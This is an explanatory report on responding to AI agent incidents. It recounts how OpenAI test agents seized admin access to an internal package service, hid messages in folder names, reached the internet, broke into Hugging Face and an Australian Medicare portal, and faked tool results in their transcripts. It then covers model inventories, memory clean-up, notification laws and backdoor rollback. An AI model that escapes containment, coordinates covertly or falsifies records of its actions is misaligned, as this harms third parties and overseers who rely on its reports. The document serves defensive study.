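Scheduled jobs can go weeks without running, so staff have to read the schedules instead of waiting for a job to run. If the model had administrator access to a server, staff can't be sure they have found every change it made. Rebuilding the server also removes any they missed.

The payroll company has to correct some of the model's actions by restoring its employees' bank details from a reliable record and warning anyone who received a false message to ignore it.

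### How the first containment at OpenAI failed

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards and were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. They ran in isolated virtual machines without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through OpenAI's internal Artifactory service. Many of the agents shared one Artifactory credential.

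Agents in training runs had been misusing Artifactory since May. They left notes there that other agents found and answered, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May, agents also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

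On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created their own accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept their administrator access for about another eight days and installed plugins that let them run commands on the service.

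OpenAI discovered the takeover only after the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders shut the service down on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. In the rebuilt service, agents no longer had the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the known route to administrator access. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which was evidence that the known route to the internet was closed but could not rule out other routes.

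OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through Artifactory again, this time using a vulnerability OpenAI had not known about. By that evening they had a new message board, with messages written into folder names.

The rebuild wiped the old board as a side effect, but it could not change what the models had learned. Some of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate, which probably made using Artifactory a more obvious idea. Responders removed the agents' notes, then put a model with the same habit back into a similar environment.

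### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The new board kept agents' discoveries available after those agents had stopped. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that was running out of budget and passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym was scored.

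The agents started with Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public online. Between 11 and 13 July they combined these with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also took production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories.

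Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the two flaws in dataset processing that had let the agents in, removed the agents from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised servers. It replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their own access tokens. The company also verified that its container images and published packages were clean and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

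Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out which credentials the agents had touched. Commercial models refused the task because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

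Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, but activity on the message board had fallen sharply before then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Anyone who looked only at the volume of attacks could have attributed the decline to the lockout, although it began a day earlier. Some of the remaining agents mistook the lockout for a temporary fault and decided to wait, and one considered creating a new token to replace an expired one.

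Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents these were and could not stop them at the source. On 13 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens.

### A leftover key and a second clean-up

On 19 July, a different internal model, in a separate evaluation run, found key material and code for making tokens that earlier activity had left in Artifactory's cache. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read both without logging in. The model's agents used them to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, because the key worked for anyone who had it.

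Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created public network entry points that may have exposed part of the internal system to the internet. Monitoring had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

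In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. These counts don't show whether responders found everything, so OpenAI also reinstalled the servers it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially cut all outbound network access from the research environment, and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

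Responders also discovered the connection to Hugging Face during the clean-up. Agents had been storing files in somebody else's account on an outside service, and responders preserved those files before removing them. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had found the same account, and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its own investigation. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data.

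OpenAI (2026) later reported that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI could not secure these accounts by changing its own systems, so it had to contact the services' owners.

Outsiders have limited evidence about how complete the clean-up was. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise and the planned remediation. They found that agents communicated mostly through the main message board, but also through other parts of Artifactory, outside file services and Hugging Face datasets. Deleting only the main board would have left the other channels open.

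Agents' transcripts may also be an unreliable list of what to remove. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied contained faked tool results, all apparently small tests. In the most advanced method, the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing how those logs relate to the transcripts the outside investigators received. Either way, responders should compare transcripts with network, database and server records, which an agent would have to alter separately.

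### Finding every checkpoint and derivative

OpenAI also had to find every copy of the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked down. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

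On 28 July, the company announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which staff had missed. The announcement may still have been accurate, since it concerned only one model. But the earlier report that everything had stopped was wrong for at least six days. The missed checkpoint had little traffic, so a search for busy servers could easily have overlooked it.

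An operator can make the search for leftover copies of a model more reliable by keeping an inventory of checkpoints from the start of training. Each entry should list the checkpoint's digest, all its storage locations, the services that run it and the checkpoint it came from. Staff can then search storage for the digest and compare the inventory with what each server has loaded. They need both checks because a server can keep running a model from memory after someone deletes the file.

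The inventory of copies needs separate entries for derivatives, which include further-trained versions of a checkpoint and separate models trained on its outputs. A search for the original digest will not find either kind, and both may have picked up the behaviour that caused the incident, since models can pass traits to one another through training data. If the records are incomplete, staff can search training logs for jobs that loaded the suspect checkpoint or used its outputs. They can also ask the teams that had access to it, because a researcher may have made a private copy without running a formal training job.

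### Clearing an agent's memory

An agent's memory is any place where it can write something and later read it back. Products often have a store labelled as memory, but an agent can also use a support ticket, a wiki page or a comment in a code file. According to OpenAI, its agents' message boards often began when one agent left a note for itself and others came across it.

Deleting everything the agent remembers is the safest way to remove a planted instruction, but it also deletes customers' preferences and unfinished work. Staff can delete selectively if each entry records when it was written, which session wrote it and what it was based on. Suppose an attacker plants a false approval in the payroll assistant's memory on Monday, and on Tuesday the assistant includes it in a summary of the week's work. Removing Monday's entry leaves the approval in Tuesday's summary. Staff have to find and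 delete every entry derived from the false approval as well, or restore a copy of the memory from before Monday.

Searching for the exact wording of the planted instruction will miss paraphrases, so staff also need to read entries on the same subject. They can then start fresh sessions and ask about changes to bank details several times, in different words. A single correct answer is weak evidence that the bad entry is gone, because the assistant may not have retrieved it that time. Staff should also mark or delete contaminated backups, or a later restoration could bring the instruction back.

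### What carries over to customer deployments

The incident is a poor guide to how customers' agents behave, because safeguards were reduced and some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells. In tests after the incident, ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

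Containment mistakes are more likely to recur, because they don't depend on how often an agent misbehaves. If ten customer-service agents share one database login, staff can't cut off one without cutting off all ten, and they can't tell from the database logs which one acted. Giving each agent separate, short-lived credentials solves both problems. Package services and shared drives can also give an isolated agent a route out, so both need the same restrictions and monitoring as a direct internet connection.

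The responders who saw the message board in June and those who rebuilt Artifactory in July needed the same information. Teams at a smaller company can also need the same information, for example if the support team handles complaints about an assistant while the security team investigates a strange login. A shared incident record would help both teams see the connection.

Most customers can't search for checkpoints, because the provider holds the weights. They can stop sending requests to the model, revoke its tools' credentials, and ask the provider which related versions it has withdrawn. Customers who switch to another provider's model still need to take these steps, because the new model may find the same key in the same folder.

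### Weights outside the operator's reach

An operator cannot delete a stolen copy of a model's weights or confirm that somebody else has deleted it. A thief who returns or destroys one copy may have kept another.

Theft can also be quick. Copying the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier storage example takes about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, or about 31 hours if the thief uses only 1% of that speed to avoid attention. Responders can compare outbound traffic with the size of the weight files, but they have to add up small transfers over several days and look for other routes, such as a cloud backup shared with an outside account.

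If the stolen files are encrypted, the operator should find out immediately whether the thief also has the key. Destroying every copy of the key makes the stolen files useless, unless someone has kept a decrypted version. Re-encrypting the operator's own copies under a new key protects them from later theft, but the old key will still open the stolen ones.

Once a thief has readable weights, the operator can only limit the consequences. It can ask hosting companies to remove public copies and give them file hashes so they can block exact copies. It can also take people it can identify to court. It should assume that attackers will test prompts on the stolen copy, without limits or monitoring, and then try the successful ones on the live service. The operator can look for these prompts by attacking its own copy, and update its filters before others use them. If the model is good at finding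 software flaws, the operator could also help the owners of widely used software find and repair those flaws before attackers exploit them.

The publisher of openly released weights can take down the download page, but it depends on users to replace the copies they already have. Some may keep the old files because they prefer them or because nobody remembers which product contains them. A company that builds on open models needs its own inventory of where each one runs, since the publisher usually can't provide one.

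## Meeting notification deadlines with incomplete facts

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident, the shortest of which are 24 hours, can expire while staff are still searching for leftover credentials and copies. An operator often has to report before it knows the cause, and sometimes before it can show that its own model was involved.

### Duties written for AI

The notification window is the time a law or contract allows between a defined starting event and a report. AI-specific rules differ in what starts the window and how long it lasts.

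| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | What starts the clock | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones), to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Not specified | Without undue delay | No schedule |
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers of such models that signed its safety chapter, to the AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
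| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incident | A causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | Immediately, and within 15 days at most (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement) | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended reports allowed |
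| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incident | A determination that one occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No schedule |

Illinois SB 315 adds another state reporting regime. Developers need to check the enacted text for what triggers a report, when the deadline starts running, and when the law takes effect, because a report filed on day 15 would meet California's deadline but miss a 72-hour deadline like New York's.

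Article 73 has little practical effect so far. The EU's AI omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, hardly any provider can be required to report under Article 73. Article 55, which covers models rather than high-risk systems, has applied since August 2025. It sets no deadlines, but the voluntary Code of Practice does, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55.

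The two main triggers are narrower than they sound. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations. Two of them, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception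 during a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's amended law follows California's approach closely.

California would therefore not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody was hurt or the theft fell under another reportable category. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it, because the Code expressly counts weight exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach.

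Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. An emergency rollback is containment rather than investigation, but it can destroy the same evidence. Copying the suspect version first protects the provider whether or not the rule covers rollbacks.

### General cybersecurity and privacy duties

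An incident that AI-specific rules don't cover may still have to be reported under general rules, because those depend on what happened to a system or its data, whether or not a model caused it.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | What starts the clock | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and hardware products | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Awareness | 24 hours | At 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the 72-hour report (incident) |
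| NIS2, an EU directive applied through national laws | Essential and important organisations, such as energy, health and cloud companies | Significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours | At 72 hours, then a final report one month later |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | Further facts in phases |
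| US SEC rule on cybersecurity disclosure | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days | Amended filing when missing facts become available |
| US CIRCIA | Covered organisations in critical infrastructure | Covered cyber incident | Reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Supplements with substantial new information |

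The duty to report under CIRCIA begins only when a final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A company in a critical sector should confirm the rule's effective date before it treats the 72-hour deadline as binding.

The SEC's four-day period starts when a company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company has to make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The report is public, unlike most of the others.

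The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR notification deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches that pose a high risk. The proposal is part of a separate omnibus on data and cybersecurity, so the AI omnibus did not change the 72-hour deadline.

Contracts can set shorter deadlines than any of these laws. Whatever the contract says, the GDPR requires a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to tell that customer about a breach without undue delay, because the customer usually has to make the official report.

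### When the clock starts

Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, an organisation is considered aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach happened, but the notification period starts once it is aware, even if it does not yet know how the breach happened.

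California's statute starts the notification period when a developer discovers a critical safety incident but does not define discovery. A developer could argue that it has discovered only an anomaly until it knows that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's wording leaves less room for this argument, because the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot gain time simply by postponing a formal decision.

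These starting points are easier to dispute when the model is opaque. Suppose an employee's bank details change at 01:10 and staff notice at 09:00. Under the GDPR, the cause hardly matters, because the unauthorised alteration of personal data is itself a breach. Under the EU Code, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Staff might suspect a stolen password at 09:00, see the assistant's name in the database log at 11:00, and find the planted instruction two days later. If the cause lies in training, they may never establish it with certainty, so a company that waited for proof could postpone its report indefinitely.

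Both the Code and Article 73 reduce this problem because they require only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. At 11:00 the log shows that the assistant was probably involved, although someone else might have used its credentials. The company can count the deadline from 11:00 and say in its report that the link is unconfirmed. It should also record who learned each fact and when, because a regulator that later disputes the starting point will look at messages and alerts as well as the company's formal conclusion.

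Even under a strict awareness rule, evidence of an incident may sit in logs for months before anybody reads it. A company that monitors its agents poorly will usually become aware later than one that monitors them well, so its reporting deadline will also fall later. Deadlines that run from awareness therefore need to be paired with a separate duty to monitor.

### An incident discovered on a Thursday

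Suppose the payroll company is in the EU and in a sector that NIS2 covers. At 09:00 UTC on Thursday 4 March 2027, staff confirm that overnight the assistant changed the bank details of about 400 employees, some of whom live in another member state. Salaries go out on Friday. The company judges the incident significant under NIS2 and reportable under the GDPR.

The 24-hour window ends at 09:00 on Friday 5 March. The 72-hour window ends at 09:00 on Sunday 7 March, when few of the company's lawyers or suppliers will be at work. EU rules on time limits do not extend a period measured in hours when it ends on a weekend. They do exclude the hour in which the starting event falls, which may add an hour, but the company should plan for the earlier time. It should also decide on Thursday who will approve Sunday's report.

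If the company were listed in the United States and decided on Thursday that the incident was material, its SEC filing would be due on Wednesday 10 March. A frontier developer that discovered a critical safety incident at the same moment would have until Friday 19 March to report it in California.

| Question | By Friday, 09:00 | By Sunday, 09:00 | Possibly weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | An approximate count from the database | A corrected count, checked against a backup | Errors in older records |
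| Has it stopped? | Write access is off, and no further changes have appeared | Other credentials and scheduled jobs checked | Whether anything dormant remains |
| Did data leave? | Unknown | A partial answer from network logs | A fuller answer from outside services |
| What caused it? | Several suspects | A likely cause | Confirmation, or a conclusion that nobody can confirm it |

The early warning under NIS2 has to state whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It does not require a root cause. A first notice might read:

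> At 09:00 UTC on 4 March 2027 we confirmed that our AI payroll assistant had changed the bank details of about 412 employees, some of whom live in another member state. The earliest change we have found so far was at 01:10 UTC. We removed the assistant's write access at 09:20 and have seen no changes since. Our bank is holding salary payments to the changed accounts. We suspect a malicious act but have not confirmed one. We do not know the cause, and we have not yet checked whether the assistant read or sent other personal data. Our incident lead can be reached by phone all weekend. We will send an update by 09:00 UTC on 7 March.

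By Sunday, the company must give NIS2 authorities an initial assessment of severity and impact, together with any technical signs of the attack that it has. Its GDPR report needs the kinds of data involved, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact. The update could supply most of this:

> This corrects and extends our notice of 5 March. The assistant changed 431 employees' bank details, 19 more than we first counted. The changes began after a document containing instructions to the assistant entered its search index at 00:52 UTC on 4 March. We consider the document the likely cause but have not reproduced the changes. The assistant also read about 2,300 salary records. We have found no transfer of them, but two hours of network logs from the period are missing. We have restored the bank details from a backup, told the affected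 employees and removed the document. The assistant remains read-only. We will send the document's digest and the false account numbers through your secure channel. We will submit our final report by 7 April.

The corrected count doesn't contradict the first notice, which called its number approximate. The wording about salary records matters more, because "we found no evidence that data left" can mean either that staff searched complete logs or that they barely looked. The update therefore also identifies the missing logs.

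The company should warn the bank and the employees before Friday morning. The bank can hold a payment more easily than anyone can recover a salary already sent to a false account, and this warning needs far fewer facts than an official report.

### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company told the agency responsible for the site nearly three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

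OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where the agency Services Australia publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. The agent got into the portal's server and retrieved both public and non-public data.

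No one at OpenAI or the agency reported the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing old agent runs, and its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

According to the email, a model had run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in. OpenAI said the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

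Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email that day. Staff found it in a daily inbox check at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September and began to assess it. On Monday they started to validate the vulnerability, the agency's security chief alerted other technology executives, and analysts worked overnight. The team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox was prone to hoaxes, and that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could have managed it better. The agency reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, states that the agency that reported the breach did not contact OpenAI for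 details until 22 September.

The news reached other parts of government slowly too. The tabled documents show that it took nine days from the email to inform the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York about two weeks after the email.

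| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to the signals directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Signals directorate to first contact with OpenAI | 15 to 22 September | 7 days |

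The delay was 83 days in Australian dates. The widely reported figure of 84 days runs from 18 June to 10 September, which mixes two time zones. Detection took 54 days, almost two-thirds of the delay, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. A 72-hour notification deadline, counted from OpenAI's internal record, would have saved 26 days.

Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay, calling the manner of notification "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. That failure is important because the government had no other source of information. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might have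 gone undiscovered without the email.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. Information Age quotes his revised view that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September.

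OpenAI waited 29 days for better facts and still got an important one wrong in its first notice. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the apology, reports that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials. An agency that relied on the email might have left working passwords in place.

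On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent the agency a short warning that the server accepted commands from the public interface, that OpenAI's model had used this, and that the company was still checking what the model had taken. The agency could then have closed the vulnerability four weeks earlier. During those weeks, any other attacker who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI had given Hugging Face this kind of notice in July, while its own clean-up was still under way.

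According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would report such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner" and had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Under their promises, each company still decides for itself when an agent's behaviour amounts to a breach.

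### Whether the AI-specific duties covered it

None of the AI-specific rules clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and none would have required it to tell Services Australia.

Article 73 does not cover the incident because the high-risk rules did not yet apply, the agent was not a high-risk product on the EU market, and the breach happened in Australia. Article 55 has a wider territorial reach because it covers providers that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, but the incident would still have to be serious. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and no report describes a death, a disrupted service or serious damage. The model was also internal and OpenAI did not intend to release it, whereas the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market.

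The Code of Practice comes closest. OpenAI signed it, and it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If that deadline applied to an unreleased model's intrusion into a foreign website, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, five days after the internal record. OpenAI could argue that a breach exposing aggregate statistics was not serious and that the Code did not cover the model. Even if OpenAI lost on both points, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels.

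The incident falls within the territorial scope of California's law, since OpenAI is based in the state and the report form includes a question about internal use of a model, but it is hard to fit within the law's definition of a reportable incident. The agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It got around the portal's restrictions, but published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI to escape the company's monitoring, and one intrusion into a statistics server would be weak evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force, and much the same objection would apply to it. Illinois SB 315 could have applied only if it was in force by August and its reporting requirement covered unauthorised access that hurt no one.

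General breach laws would not have filled the gap either. They mostly require the organisation whose systems or data were affected to report the breach, and Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed. The attacker's operator did know about it. But ordinary attackers do not report themselves, so lawmakers had little reason to require such operators to report until agents began breaking into other organisations' systems by accident.

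### Australia's proposed duty

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require companies developing "frontier AI" to notify it of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these requirements. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the announcement came without draft legislation or a start date. The announcement also did not define a frontier AI company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly", or set the penalties.

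The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such a requirement would be much broader than the American state laws, because a model can misbehave without injuring anyone.

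OpenAI's activity at other Australian sites in June shows how hard the definition will be to write. IT-Online relays the company's account of three more cases:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that itself supplies credentials. The system returned configuration details and operational logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
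- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public. Their attempts to bypass access controls failed.

A rule limited to successful breaches would not cover the failed attempts at the institute, although they came shortly before the successful one at the Medicare portal. A rule that covered every unexpected download would produce many reports about public data. The institute's case suggests a workable compromise, which is to require a report when an agent tries to get around an access control, whether or not it succeeds, but not when it uses public pages.

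In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in UK safeguards. The committee also wants near misses reported, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Companies may be reluctant to describe break-ins by their own agents because the description could become evidence against them. The rapid review recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use what a company discloses. A parliamentary committee went further in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that, under the committee's proposal, regulators could not base penalties on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity.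 They could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. This seems a reasonable trade-off for more detailed reports, provided that it does not also excuse late reporting. The committee's 46 recommendations, which also call for clear reporting deadlines, do not change the law by themselves.

### The costs of early notice

Early reports include more false alarms. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Suppose a developer sends 100 warnings at the first credible sign, 80 turn out to be false alarms, and each takes the recipient four hours to check. The false alarms waste 320 hours of other people's time, but the 20 organisations with a real problem can start fixing it weeks earlier. This trade-off is usually worthwhile if the warnings include a server, a time and a suspected method, but not if they mention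 only possible unusual activity, because recipients then can't tell where to look.

False alarms do more harm when they all go to the same recipient. A regulator that receives thousands of vague reports may miss the serious one. Services Australia's staff, for example, had to pick OpenAI's email out of an inbox that attracted hoaxes. A regulator that widens its definition of an incident therefore needs a severity rating or a separate route for near misses, and enough staff to read both kinds of report. A 24-hour deadline for the sender achieves little if the recipient checks its inbox once a day and then takes more than a week to tell the national coordinator.

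The sender can reduce the delay by using more than one channel. For a breach of a government website, it can phone the agency's security team, notify the national cyber agency at the same time, and ask each to confirm receipt. It should give a contact the recipient can verify independently, because an unexpected email claiming that an AI has broken into a server looks much like a hoax. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a few hours, the sender should try someone more senior.

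Technical detail creates a different risk, because an attacker could use a message that explains how to run commands on a government server. A shared public inbox is a poor place for such a message. The first notice can name the affected system, recommend an immediate precaution such as taking the reporting interface offline, and offer to send the exact method through an encrypted channel. OpenAI's offer to provide supporting evidence separately was sensible for this reason, though its email already described the type of flaw.

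Public disclosure can wait longer than a private warning. On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware observes that the six reports published with it apparently did not mention the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts incidents that affect third parties on its "Slow Track", under which it aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Attackers could exploit a vulnerability that its owner has yet to close, which is a good reason to withhold the details from the public and to tell the owner urgently.

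## Hidden behaviour that an earlier version may share

A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and related models often share faults. Developers usually train a base model on a very large collection of text, then train it further on smaller sets of examples to make each release. Anything the base model learned, including unwanted behaviour, can carry over to every release made from it.

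### One base model and three releases

Suppose a software company trains a base model in January, then makes release 1 in March, release 2 in June and release 3 in September, each directly from the base model. In October an accountant notices that release 3 approves any invoice containing one odd phrase, which suggests a backdoor. The company wants to return to release 2, but the right choice depends on which stage of training included the poisoned examples.

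| Where the poisoned examples entered | Releases that may have the backdoor | Last trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's training data | 1, 2 and 3 | None of the three releases |
| Examples used only for release 3 | 3 | Release 2 |
| Examples added for release 2 and reused for release 3 | 2 and 3 | Release 1 |
| Examples used only for release 2, which then wrote training text for release 3 | 2, and possibly 3 | Release 1 |

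If the base model learned the backdoor, release 2 may well approve the same invoices. The rollback could still appear to work, because hardly anyone except the attacker types the phrase. If the company had built each release on the one before, a backdoor in release 2 could have passed to release 3 even if it hadn't reused the examples.

Staff can find the last trusted version from their checkpoint inventory if it also lists, for each training run, the dataset digests and any models that generated part of the data. They mark each run that used the poisoned examples, then every version that descends from those runs or was trained on their outputs. The newest unmarked version is the candidate. The date the bad files reached the company's storage is not enough to identify it, because a run may have used them months later or never.

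Going back to an earlier checkpoint from the same run rarely helps. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a 60-day run, the model will train on the first one after about six hours on average, so almost every saved checkpoint will have been trained on some of them.

Often the company knows only a range of dates when an intruder could have changed the training data. If staff last checked the data against an archived copy on 1 February and discovered the intruder's access in October, the change could have happened on any day in between. Staff therefore have to assume it happened as early as 1 February. The company can still use the January base model to make a new release, but all three existing releases remain suspect.

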